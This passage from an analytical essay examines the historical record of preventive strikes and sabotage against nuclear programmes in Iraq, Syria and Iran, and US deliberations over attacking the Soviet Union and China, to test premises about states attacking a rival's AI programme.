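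Any assessment of the Osirak raid also depends on the period it covers. In 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected these to be ready by 1993 or 1994, and David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimates that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Saddam invaded Kuwait before he had a weapon, and the war that followed ended the programme. If he had waited, the raid might now be a standard example of how bombing backfires. It probably delayed the programme only slightly, and may have sped it up.

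### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that North Korea had helped build at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* describes the project as a brazen attempt at a secret weapons programme by a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in otherwise good standing. It was a gas-graphite reactor, the type France had refused to sell Iraq, and Syria had not told international inspectors about it. It therefore lacked the safeguards that made Osirak hard to misuse.

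Israel announced the Osirak raid the next day, but it did not publicly acknowledge bombing al-Kibar until 2018. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and said the planes had hit an unused military building. It bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop inspectors and others from learning more, as Fuhrmann notes. Inspectors visited in June 2008, found traces of uranium, and concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

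Syria did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it rebuilt the reactor. Israel's silence may have helped, because it let President Bashar al-Assad act as if he had lost nothing important. But the Arms Control Association article treats al-Kibar as an exception to the lesson of Osirak, because bombing can end a programme if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Syria had depended on North Korean engineers, while Iraq had oil money and many scientists of its own.

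The Syrian raid probably caused a real delay of uncertain length. American officials knew of no plant where Syria could have separated plutonium from used fuel, so a working reactor would not by itself have given it a bomb. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor in the four years after the raid, which is reasonable evidence that the raid worked. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later captured the area around the site, so the war explains the lack of any known rebuilding after 2011 just as well as the raid does.

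### Strikes during wars

Iran was the first country to attack Osirak, in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. FlaglerLive cites a CIA assessment that the aircraft hit "only secondary buildings" at the nuclear site. The raid was meant to restrain Iraq's programme, but Iraq used it as a reason to keep inspectors out, which briefly made the programme harder to monitor.

Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr did much more damage. The plant's German builders did not return, and it supplied no electricity until 2011, after Russian engineers had completed it. The bombing helped delay the power station by many years, but it did little to block Iran's later route to a possible weapon, which was to enrich uranium at other sites.

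Bombing had a better chance in the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States and its allies controlled the air over Iraq for weeks. But American planners had only two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Some facilities survived because the attackers did not know they existed. Many bombs also missed. David Rodman, writing for The Times of Israel, notes that attackers in this war treated working reactors as fair targets for the first time, which removed a restraint that had shaped Begin's timing in 1981.

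Inspectors then destroyed much of what the bombing had missed. Their success was partly a result of the war, because Iraq let them in only because it had been defeated and the terms that ended the war required it. Sanctions also restricted Iraq's imports. Iraq still hid a great deal for years. After Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995, it handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges, according to exportcontrols.info.

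Fuhrmann says the American missile strike of 1993 significantly curtailed Iraq's work on separating uranium with magnets. But if the Iraq Survey Group was right that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, the missiles damaged equipment but did not delay an Iraqi bomb.

### The record across cases

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined whether the 16 attacks in their dataset had delayed a bomb. They found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays, and that wartime attacks were less successful because the attackers missed the important facilities or did not know where they were. They concluded that strikes work better than critics say but less well than supporters claim.

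The result for peacetime rests mainly on Osirak and al-Kibar, so anyone who accepts Braut-Hegghammer's account of Osirak is left with one clear success, al-Kibar. The better results in peacetime may also reflect the choice of easier targets. A government at peace can wait for an easy target and call off the attack if the intelligence is poor, whereas one already at war has less reason to be selective. If that explains the difference, a government at peace could expect worse results against a programme that was harder to hit.

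Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker's case under international law is weakest. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief likewise suggests that an attack may discourage a state with little nuclear infrastructure, have mixed effects on one making progress, and speed up one that has mastered the technology. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis. Iraq fits it only loosely, since by her own account the country's weapons effort was drifting in 1981, yet the attack made Saddam more determined.

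If early strikes do work better, the best time to attack a rival's AI programme would be when a government had the least evidence of the threat and would find it hardest to persuade its allies, or its own cabinet, to accept the risk.

### When strikes bought time

| | Osirak, 1981 | Iraq, 1991 | Syria, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bottleneck | For plutonium only | No | Yes, as far as is known |
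| Intelligence | Good on location, poor on purpose | Many sites missed | Good |
| Foreign help | France left, others sold equipment | Sanctions | No known replacement reactor |
| Follow-up | None against the secret programme | Years of inspection | None known |
| Probable delay | Little or none | Inspections completed what bombing had not | Several years at least |

A single bottleneck is a facility that the programme cannot do without. Osirak looked like one, but it was a bottleneck only for plutonium, and Iraq could switch to enriching uranium. The attacker therefore has to know every route to the weapon, including those the target has not yet tried, so intelligence about the target's scientists and plans is as important as intelligence about its buildings. Israel knew exactly where Osirak was, but it overestimated what the reactor could do and did not foresee how Iraq would respond to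 losing it.

A strike can delay a programme for longer if the state depends on foreign suppliers. Fuhrmann and Kreps count France's refusal to help Iraq after 1981 among the indirect benefits of the raid, because an attack can make suppliers wary of a programme. But Iraq still obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany and other equipment from Japan and Yugoslavia during the 1980s. Losing one supplier makes little difference if others are willing to sell, or don't ask what the equipment is for.

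Even a well-planned strike leaves the target with its knowledge intact and a new reason to use it. The attacker then has to keep watching and be prepared to strike again or get inspectors in. The Arms Control Association article favours inspectors, because repeated attacks may slow a determined country but will not stop it. Further strikes also become harder once the target has learned to hide and disperse its work, as Iraq did after 1981. Inspectors can search buildings that an air force would never find, but a government that still thinks it can win has little reason to admit them. Iraq admitted them in 1991 because it had lost a war to a coalition of more than thirty countries.

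## Iran: from sabotage to war

In 2015 Iran accepted intrusive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions, without first losing a war. Ten years later Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and in 2026 they went to war with it again. Iran's programme had already been the target of sabotage and assassinations, so it has now faced nearly every step on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. That makes it the fullest test of the fifth premise, that the attacker sees no easier way of dealing with the threat.

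Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. American intelligence agencies believe it ran a secret weapons project until 2003. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, most power stations need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs use about 90 percent. Iran installed its centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, at Natanz and at Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so a rival cannot tell from the equipment which one Iran wants.

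### Sabotage and assassination

Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz until some of them broke, while the operators saw normal readings. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges installed there. American officials told David Sanger of The New York Times that the wider cyber campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. David Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not interrupt the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attack, and that finding the malware may have left Iran better protected.

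Part of the disagreement is about how many machines would have failed anyway. These centrifuges were unreliable, and Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of them each year, which would have been 800 or 900. Iran also had spares, since fewer than half of the installed machines were enriching uranium in late 2009. The evidence better supports the sceptics' estimate of months than the officials' estimate of two years, because inspectors measured the plant's output, while the officials had some reason to present the operation as a success.

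Sanger reported that the sabotage was also meant to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Natanz. Israeli leaders debated an air attack between 2010 and 2012 but did not order one. Opposition from Washington and from Israel's own security chiefs helped dissuade them, and the sabotage may have too.

Assassins killed four Iranian specialists linked to the nuclear programme between January 2010 and January 2012. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb in November 2010 and within months was running Iran's atomic energy organisation. Israel killed him in June 2025. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons project before 2003. Iran blamed Israel for the assassinations and for a series of explosions at its nuclear sites.

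| Date | Attack | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Explosion in the centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz | Announced a new hall inside nearby mountains |
| November 2020 | Killing of Fakhrizadeh | Passed a law requiring enrichment to 20% and restricting inspections |
| April 2021 | Explosion that cut the power at Natanz | Began enriching to 60% within a week |
| June 2021 | Attack on a plant making centrifuge parts at Karaj | Moved the work to other sites |

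Iran had other motives for these steps, since it was already exceeding the limits it had accepted in 2015 and wanted leverage in talks with the Biden administration. But its parliament passed the law within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, and President Hassan Rouhani called enrichment to 60 percent an answer to the attack on Natanz. It is hard to argue that the sabotage of 2020 and 2021 delayed Iran's programme, because Iran could replace the machines it lost and responded by enriching uranium to a more dangerous level.

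### The agreement of 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States and five other powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,000, limited enrichment to 3.67 percent, and reduced its stock of enriched uranium from around ten tonnes to 300 kilograms. The agreement removed about 13,000 centrifuges, compared with the roughly 1,000 that Stuxnet had disabled. By American estimates, the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

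Critics in Israel and the United States objected that the main limits would lapse after 10 or 15 years, that surplus centrifuges were stored rather than destroyed, and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive from a Tehran warehouse which showed that the old weapons project had been more extensive than Iran admitted. These were reasons to worry about what Iran would do once the limits ended, but they did not show that it was breaking them, and inspectors repeatedly reported that it was not.

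President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, expecting pressure to produce a better one. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the wider inspection rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites. Talks to restore the agreement failed in 2022. By June 2025 Iran had nearly ten tonnes of enriched uranium, about as much as before the agreement, and some of it was now much closer to weapons grade.

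### Twelve days in June 2025

Attacking Iran had become less dangerous by then. In 2024 Israel had killed the leadership of Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that was Iran's strongest ally, and its air raids that October had destroyed much of Iran's long-range air defence. In December rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in Syria, which had been Iran's route to Lebanon. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

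Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, scientists and senior commanders. It called the attack pre-emptive and said Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon, according to a parliamentary briefing copied in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had taken new steps towards building one and might finish within months.

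American intelligence had judged otherwise. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the project suspended in 2003. On 12 June, the day before the attack, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in breach of its obligations. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recounts that Iran had failed since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. A few days into the war Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said it had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon.

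The two governments could partly agree on the facts and still disagree about the danger. Gabbard said that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. Israel was worried because by 2025 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one within weeks of deciding to, perhaps before anyone noticed. This was a real difficulty, but attacking because of it was preventive in the sense used here, since Israel was removing an option that nobody had shown Iran was about to use.

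The United States joined on 22 June. Its bombers dropped 14 of the heaviest conventional bombs in its arsenal on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran retaliated by firing 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar. It had given notice, and nobody died. Over the twelve-day war, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel, killing 28 or 29 people and injuring more than 3,000. The Iranian authorities counted 1,060 dead in Iran. Human Rights Activists in Iran, a group based in the United States, counted 1,190, including at least 436 civilians. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

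### How much the bombing destroyed

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme. Officials gave very different estimates of the delay in the days that followed.

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, preliminary | 24 June 2025 (leaked) | A few months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Many years |
| CIA director | 25 June | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
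| Grossi | 29 June | Some enrichment possible within months |
| Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | One to two years, probably closer to two |

The British government said on 23 June that it did not yet know the size of the setback, and that strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over decades, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 23rd June 2025* (2025). Several of the other estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Replacing the plant at Natanz, with its thousands of centrifuges, would take years, but Iran might not need years to make one bomb from uranium it already had.

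The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on the eve of the attack. Enriching about 44 kilograms of this further would yield 25 kilograms at 90 percent, roughly enough for one bomb, and leave 19 kilograms at 20 percent, so the whole stock would supply about ten bombs. Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A single group of about 170 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges could do the rest for one bomb in roughly a month, and a hall that size is far easier to hide than Natanz.

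Iran would still have to turn the material into metal and build a working weapon around it. The bombing did more damage to its ability to do this, wrecking the metal plant at Isfahan and, according to Israel, killing at least 14 scientists. How much this delayed Iran depends heavily on how close it already was to a bomb, which outsiders did not know.

Much of the 60 percent uranium seems to have survived. In March 2026 the IAEA estimated that a little over 200 kilograms of it was at Isfahan, with more at Natanz, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). The Isfahan portion alone would be enough for four bombs. It was in tunnels that no inspector has entered since the bombing. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance.

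The June 2025 attack damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but it also disrupted inspections, the main means of finding out what was left. Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the attack, but Iran suspended co-operation by law on 2 July. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran agreed with Grossi in September on a procedure for resuming inspections, then cancelled it in November after the agency's board demanded information about the uranium.

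### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Khamenei in the first strikes. Both governments said they were targeting Iran's armed forces, security forces, and nuclear and missile programmes, and both called for new leadership in Tehran, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

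Trump said he had to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. In his State of the Union address a few days earlier, he had claimed that Iran had restarted its programme. But Gabbard told Congress in written testimony in 2026 that the strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports her testimony, along with other reasons for the war given by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. He said that Israel was about to strike, which would have brought retaliation against Americans, and that Iran was building up missiles and drones to shield its nuclear work.

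The war therefore had several causes. Iran's security forces had killed thousands of protesters that January, its economy was failing, and its government looked weak enough to overthrow. The attackers also had a long-standing grievance over the nuclear programme and good reason to worry about the missing uranium. But the programme was not known to have been revived before the attack, so the decision probably owed more to Iran's weakness than to any new nuclear danger.

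Iran fought back far more widely than in 2025. Dawn's *Diplomacy pays off* reports that on the first day Iran attacked at least seven Gulf states, and an American or Israeli strike on an elementary school in southern Iran killed more than 170 people, most of them girls. Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, told MPs that by 17 March Iran had fired over 900 missiles and 3,000 drones across 13 countries (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 17th March 2026*). Air defences stopped most of them, but others hit commercial data centres and damaged ports, airports and oil and gas plants. Hezbollah joined in from Lebanon, and Israel invaded the south of the country. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

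By 6 April US forces had hit more than 13,000 targets and damaged or sunk 155 Iranian vessels, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). The two sides agreed a two-week ceasefire the next day, though Iran and Gulf states reported new attacks within hours. On 17 June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum to end the fighting, reopen the strait and negotiate over the nuclear programme. By 28 June they had exchanged more strikes, with Iran firing missiles and drones at American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain, and had again agreed to stop, as The Indian Express' *US and Iran ‘stand down’ on strikes* (2026) reported. Shipping in the strait remained the point of dispute, and after more attacks on ships and more American strikes, Trump declared the ceasefire over in July.

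Smaller-scale fighting has continued since then. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, recorded an alleged American strike on 1 September that killed five women and children at and around a wedding. Khaleej Times' *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026) described a standoff on 1 December in which the United States was blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers, while Iran was insisting that ships use its own route. Vessels had been hitting mines, and Qatar was still trying to restart the talks.

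Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 to 7,650, depending on the source. Lebanon's health ministry reports more than 4,300 dead there. At least 13 American service members died in the first 40 days. In April Iran put its losses at $270 billion, and in November the Pentagon estimated that the United States had spent $48.3 billion on the war. Higher fuel prices raised the cost of living around the world and contributed to the Republican Party's loss of Congress in November. The attackers could bear their losses, as the fourth premise requires, but these were far greater than in June 2025, when Iran's restraint may have misled them about how damaging the next war would be.

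### What is known of the programme now

Grossi told the UN Security Council on 27 October 2026 that his agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. If the estimate of a few months meant the time needed to restart these plants, it was too low. Sixteen months is already a substantial delay in Iran's known enrichment. The attacks of 2026 did further damage, including to the entrances at Natanz and to a heavy water plant.

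His statement covers only the damaged sites. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 that it had built another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency cancelled its first visit when Israel attacked. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. It had also been unable to check Iran's stock of centrifuges since February 2021, when it lost access to the workshops that made them. American officials may know more from spying, but they would have to rely on satellites and informers to find a small hidden plant that inspectors might have been able to visit on request.

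In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not say where the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium were, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The United States was offering $20 million for information. Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said the inspectors would have to wait until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions had been met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that he also suspected them of wanting to measure how well the American weapons had worked. The suspicion serves his government, but it has some basis, because an honest inspection report would show the United States which halls and tunnels its weapons had missed.

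### Whether cheaper means had run out

Both attacks interrupted negotiations. The Arms Control Association notes that the Israeli strikes of June 2025 came two days before a sixth round of talks between Washington and Tehran. The strikes of February 2026 came two days after a round in Geneva. The most effective restraint on Iran's programme had been the 2015 agreement, which the United States, one of the attackers, had abandoned while Iran was complying. The fifth premise, in its strict form, does not fit this case, because alternatives to force were still available.

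The premise concerns what leaders believe, however, and some had grounds for thinking that talks would fail. Washington was demanding that Iran give up all enrichment. Iran refused both before and after the war of June 2025, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 26, 2025* (2025) observed. Netanyahu, who had opposed the 2015 agreement from the start, would not accept any deal that left Iran with centrifuges. A government that sets its terms high enough can always conclude that means short of war have run out. A state that insisted its rival stop all AI research would soon reach the same conclusion.

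Sabotage postponed war but did not prevent it. Fifteen years passed between Stuxnet and the first open attack on Natanz, during which the United States and Iran negotiated an agreement that worked as long as both kept to it. The sabotage deserves some credit if it kept Israel from bombing in 2010 or 2012. After 2018, with no agreement in force, sabotage brought no comparable gain, and Iran responded by enriching further. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that sabotage can delay a rival until inspections replace sabotage. That happened in Iran, but American politics later ended the arrangement.

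Israel and the United States turned to airstrikes when they expected the risks to be lower. Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium grew from 2021 to 2025, and Israel could have pointed to a worsening danger in any of those years. It attacked openly after Hezbollah's defeat, the fall of Assad and the destruction of Iran's air defences, and the United States joined once Israel controlled the skies. Fear of the programme explains why both governments wanted to act, but it is a much weaker explanation of the timing. A state considering a strike on an American or Chinese AI programme would face a country with nuclear weapons and no weakness comparable to Iran's.

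The first strikes also made further strikes more likely. The United States and Israel hinted in June 2025 that they would attack again if Iran rebuilt, and eight months later they attacked without evidence that it had done so. By then nobody could inspect the sites or account for the uranium, so nobody could check suspicions about the programme. The earlier war had also suggested that Iran's retaliation would be limited. But the attackers' aims in 2026 went well beyond the nuclear programme, and they might have gone to war that winter even if all the uranium had been under seal.

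It is still unclear whether the attacks have strengthened Iran's wish for a bomb. They may have, because Iran was bombed twice even though it had stopped short of a weapon, and the strikes killed a supreme leader who had publicly forbidden nuclear weapons. His son and successor, Mojtaba, governs a country that has lost its air defences and whose allies have lost most of their strength. Yet Iran has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its foreign ministry said in April 2026 that the level of enrichment was negotiable, though not the right to enrich. Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises that an attack speeds up the nuclear programme of a state that has already mastered the technology, as Iran had. There is no public evidence of this so far, but since the bombing Iran has shut out the inspectors, who are best placed to see the first signs.

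## Attacks considered and rejected: the Soviet Union, China and North Korea

Iran was unusually weak when the United States and Israel attacked it, yet it still closed a vital shipping route in 2026. The fourth premise, that the attacker expects it can bear the retaliation, should be harder to satisfy against a stronger state. Governments have considered attacking stronger states at least four times since 1945 without doing so. The United States debated war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had many atomic bombs, looked for ways to destroy China's nuclear plants in 1963–64, and prepared to bomb a North Korean reactor in 1994. The Soviet Union hinted in 1969 that it might attack China's plants. In a statistical study, these cases appear only as attacks considered, but records of who argued for what can help explain why leaders held back.

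### The Soviet Union, 1945–54

For four years after August 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and most officials knew the monopoly would end. Some officers wanted to use it before then. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, told The New York Times in 1946 that the only defence against an atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts". In June 1948 staff and students at the Air War College concluded that lasting security required attacking the Soviet Union before it had such weapons. Some civilians agreed, including William Bullitt, a former ambassador to Moscow. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the monopoly to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons, even at the risk of war. RAND points out that the air force generals also had a professional interest in a strategy that would require more bombers.

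The force they wanted to use was tiny. The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in July 1947 and 50 a year later. In December 1946 it had 30 bombers able to carry them, and for many Soviet targets the crews would have had to fly one way. Planners relied largely on pre-war maps and information that Germany had collected during the war.

In 1948 James Forrestal, the US defence secretary, asked for an assessment of the planned atomic offensive against the Soviet Union. A committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reported the following May that the offensive would cause 6 to 8 million casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to make Moscow surrender or to stop the Soviet army advancing quickly into Western Europe. A second study, in January 1950, estimated that 70 to 85 percent of the bombers would reach their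 targets and that the bombs would destroy between half and two thirds of the industry near where they fell. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that the offensive would have destroyed 35 to 57 percent of the industry it targeted.

Retaliation was a serious obstacle to an American attack even before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, because the Soviets could overrun America's allies, though they could do little to American cities.

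NSC-68, a classified US strategy review from April 1950, described the Soviet Union as driven by a "new fanatic faith" but rejected preventive war. It predicted that the Kremlin would survive an atomic attack and go on to dominate most or all of Eurasia, and that many people in Western Europe would doubt that the war was just. It did support pre-emption, meaning that the United States should strike first, if it could, when a Soviet attack was already on its way.

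The Korean War revived the idea that summer. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, called on the United States to become the "first aggressor for peace". Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, proposed fighting China from the air and sea and bombing the Soviet Union if it joined in. President Truman dismissed Symington's paper as "bunk" and rebuked Matthews. He also had the air force remove Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its university, who had told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week. But according to RAND, Truman's diary shows that he considered sending Stalin a nuclear ultimatum to end the war.

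By the middle of 1953, the United States had about 1,000 atomic bombs. The year before, it had estimated that the Soviet Union had about 50. In August the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, which suggested that the American lead would not last. President Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that an endless arms race might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, he thought they would have to ask whether "our duty to future generations" required them to start a war at the best moment.

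In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, briefed Eisenhower on a proposal to provoke a war before the Soviet Union could badly damage the United States. He did not commit himself. The next month he asked the National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight, adding that he had raised the question before and "had never done so facetiously". In January 1955 he approved a policy that rejected preventive war and any act meant to provoke war.

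RAND considers it almost certain that Eisenhower never came close to choosing war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"*, named for the shrinking American lead, argues that thinking about preventive war was surprisingly widespread in Washington until late 1954. Eisenhower's repeated questions support Trachtenberg's view that the idea was taken seriously, but RAND's account mentions no order from him to prepare for such a war.

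Eisenhower decided against an attack partly because he thought occupying the Soviet Union would be far beyond American resources. He once remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. Dulles worried that America's alliances would break up as allies grew more afraid of being caught in a nuclear war. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief, called the study group's proposal contrary to every principle on which the nation was founded. In a Gallup poll that year, 75 percent of Americans opposed going to war while the United States still had the advantage, and fewer than 14 percent supported it.

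RAND treats moral objection as the main obstacle. One argument for this view is that most opponents of preventive war did not know how small the American atomic stockpile was, because its size was secret. Even Truman received no formal briefing on it until April 1947. These opponents may have thought the United States could win, so they must have had some other reason for rejecting war. Public denunciations are weak evidence of private belief, but Ridgway recorded his moral objection in a memorandum. The objection also had limits. In 1956 Eisenhower told the Joint Chiefs that in a general war he would launch the bombers as soon as he learned that Russian troops were on the move.

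A military study completed in February 1955 gave Eisenhower further reason for caution. It estimated that an atomic offensive would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc and still might not stop the Soviet Union from using its own atomic weapons. The finding came a month after his decision and so cannot explain it, though he may well have suspected as much.

### China, 1963–64

American officials spent nearly two years looking for ways to prevent China's first nuclear test. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the search from declassified files. President Kennedy drove the search. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics to an "intolerable" degree. Kennedy told a French minister that the Chinese would be perfectly prepared to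 sacrifice hundreds of millions of their own lives for Mao Zedong's policies.

William Foster, Kennedy's arms control director, remembered the president wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants, since there were only a couple. Kennedy hoped to achieve the effect of bombing with only the political risk of sabotage. Over the following months, his advisers found no way to do this.

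In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs reported on how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. Their options ranged from diplomacy, sabotage and blockade to air raids and the use of one tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, a hawkish air force commander, signed the covering memo. He called it "unrealistic to use overt military force", because China might not keep a promise made under pressure and was likely to retaliate. But he thought Soviet co-operation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly backed down.

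This made Moscow's attitude crucial. The Soviet Union had stopped helping China's nuclear programme in 1959, and the two governments were publicly denouncing each other. In May 1963 Bundy invited Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, to a private exchange of views on the Chinese bomb. Dobrynin instead complained about an American plan for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a say in nuclear weapons. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, drafted joint measures that began with persuasion and ended with American and Soviet aircraft bombing Chinese plants. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the NATO force in return for Soviet help, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

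In July W. Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest in either. He said that a nuclear China would become "more restrained", because countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing, and RAND found no record that Harriman raised a military strike with Khrushchev.

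Kennedy's officials then considered acting without Soviet help. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far inland without being shot down. He also wanted to avoid repeating the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two governments agreed to study the idea. In December the Joint Chiefs reported that conventional bombing was feasible but suggested considering nuclear weapons, probably because the conventional plan needed so many sorties.

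The planners also misunderstood the programme. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was instead enriching uranium for the bomb at a plant in Lanzhou. American aircraft had photographed the Lanzhou plant, but in July 1963 officials thought it was too small to make bomb material. It was months away from producing enough for a weapon. A raid that concentrated on Baotou would have left China's quickest route to a bomb intact.

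Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied what China could do with a bomb and concluded in an October 1963 paper that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. The United States could devastate China, and for many years China would be unable to do the same. He argued that even intercontinental missiles would not remove "this basic asymmetry", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He thought China wanted the weapon to deter attack and would be very unlikely to use it first unless the mainland was under serious attack. He was more worried about the political effects, because frightened neighbours might loosen their ties with Washington.

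Johnson then examined the case for an attack directly. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises his papers. He accepted that destroying China's programme would greatly reduce India's immediate reason to build its own bomb. But the United States could not be sure of eliminating the whole programme, China could rebuild it, and the political damage would last a long time. The Diplomat's title exaggerates his influence, since senior officials went on discussing force for another year. But Rusk received his work favourably, and its main conclusions reached President Lyndon Johnson in the spring of 1964.

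Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, thought this far too optimistic. He argued in September 1964 that the Soviet arsenal had also been small at first, and that the long-term effects of a Chinese one would be "horrendous". He proposed a non-nuclear raid on the two main plants, which he hoped would delay China by two to five years. Robert Johnson replied that a single attack would not be enough. Other officials worried about the precedent, and asked whether Egypt might then feel free to bomb Israel's reactor.

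On 15 September 1964 Rusk, Bundy, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the CIA director John McCone agreed that they did not favour an unprovoked American attack at that time. But they wanted to ask Moscow about joint measures, possibly including "preventive military action", and President Johnson approved. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with Dobrynin over lunch. The ambassador seemed to regard the Chinese bomb as a fact already. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

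RAND concludes that the greatest obstacle to an attack was the failure to get Soviet help. Burr and Richelson add that the administration faced an election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. They found that officials considered force for months after China's nuclear test, whereas RAND suggests the discussion ended with it. By then, however, top officials no longer thought force viable unless China attacked a neighbour first. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to advise on the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Gavin, the committee examined options as extreme as preventive action against allies, then recommended using every policy short of preventive action.

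### China, 1969

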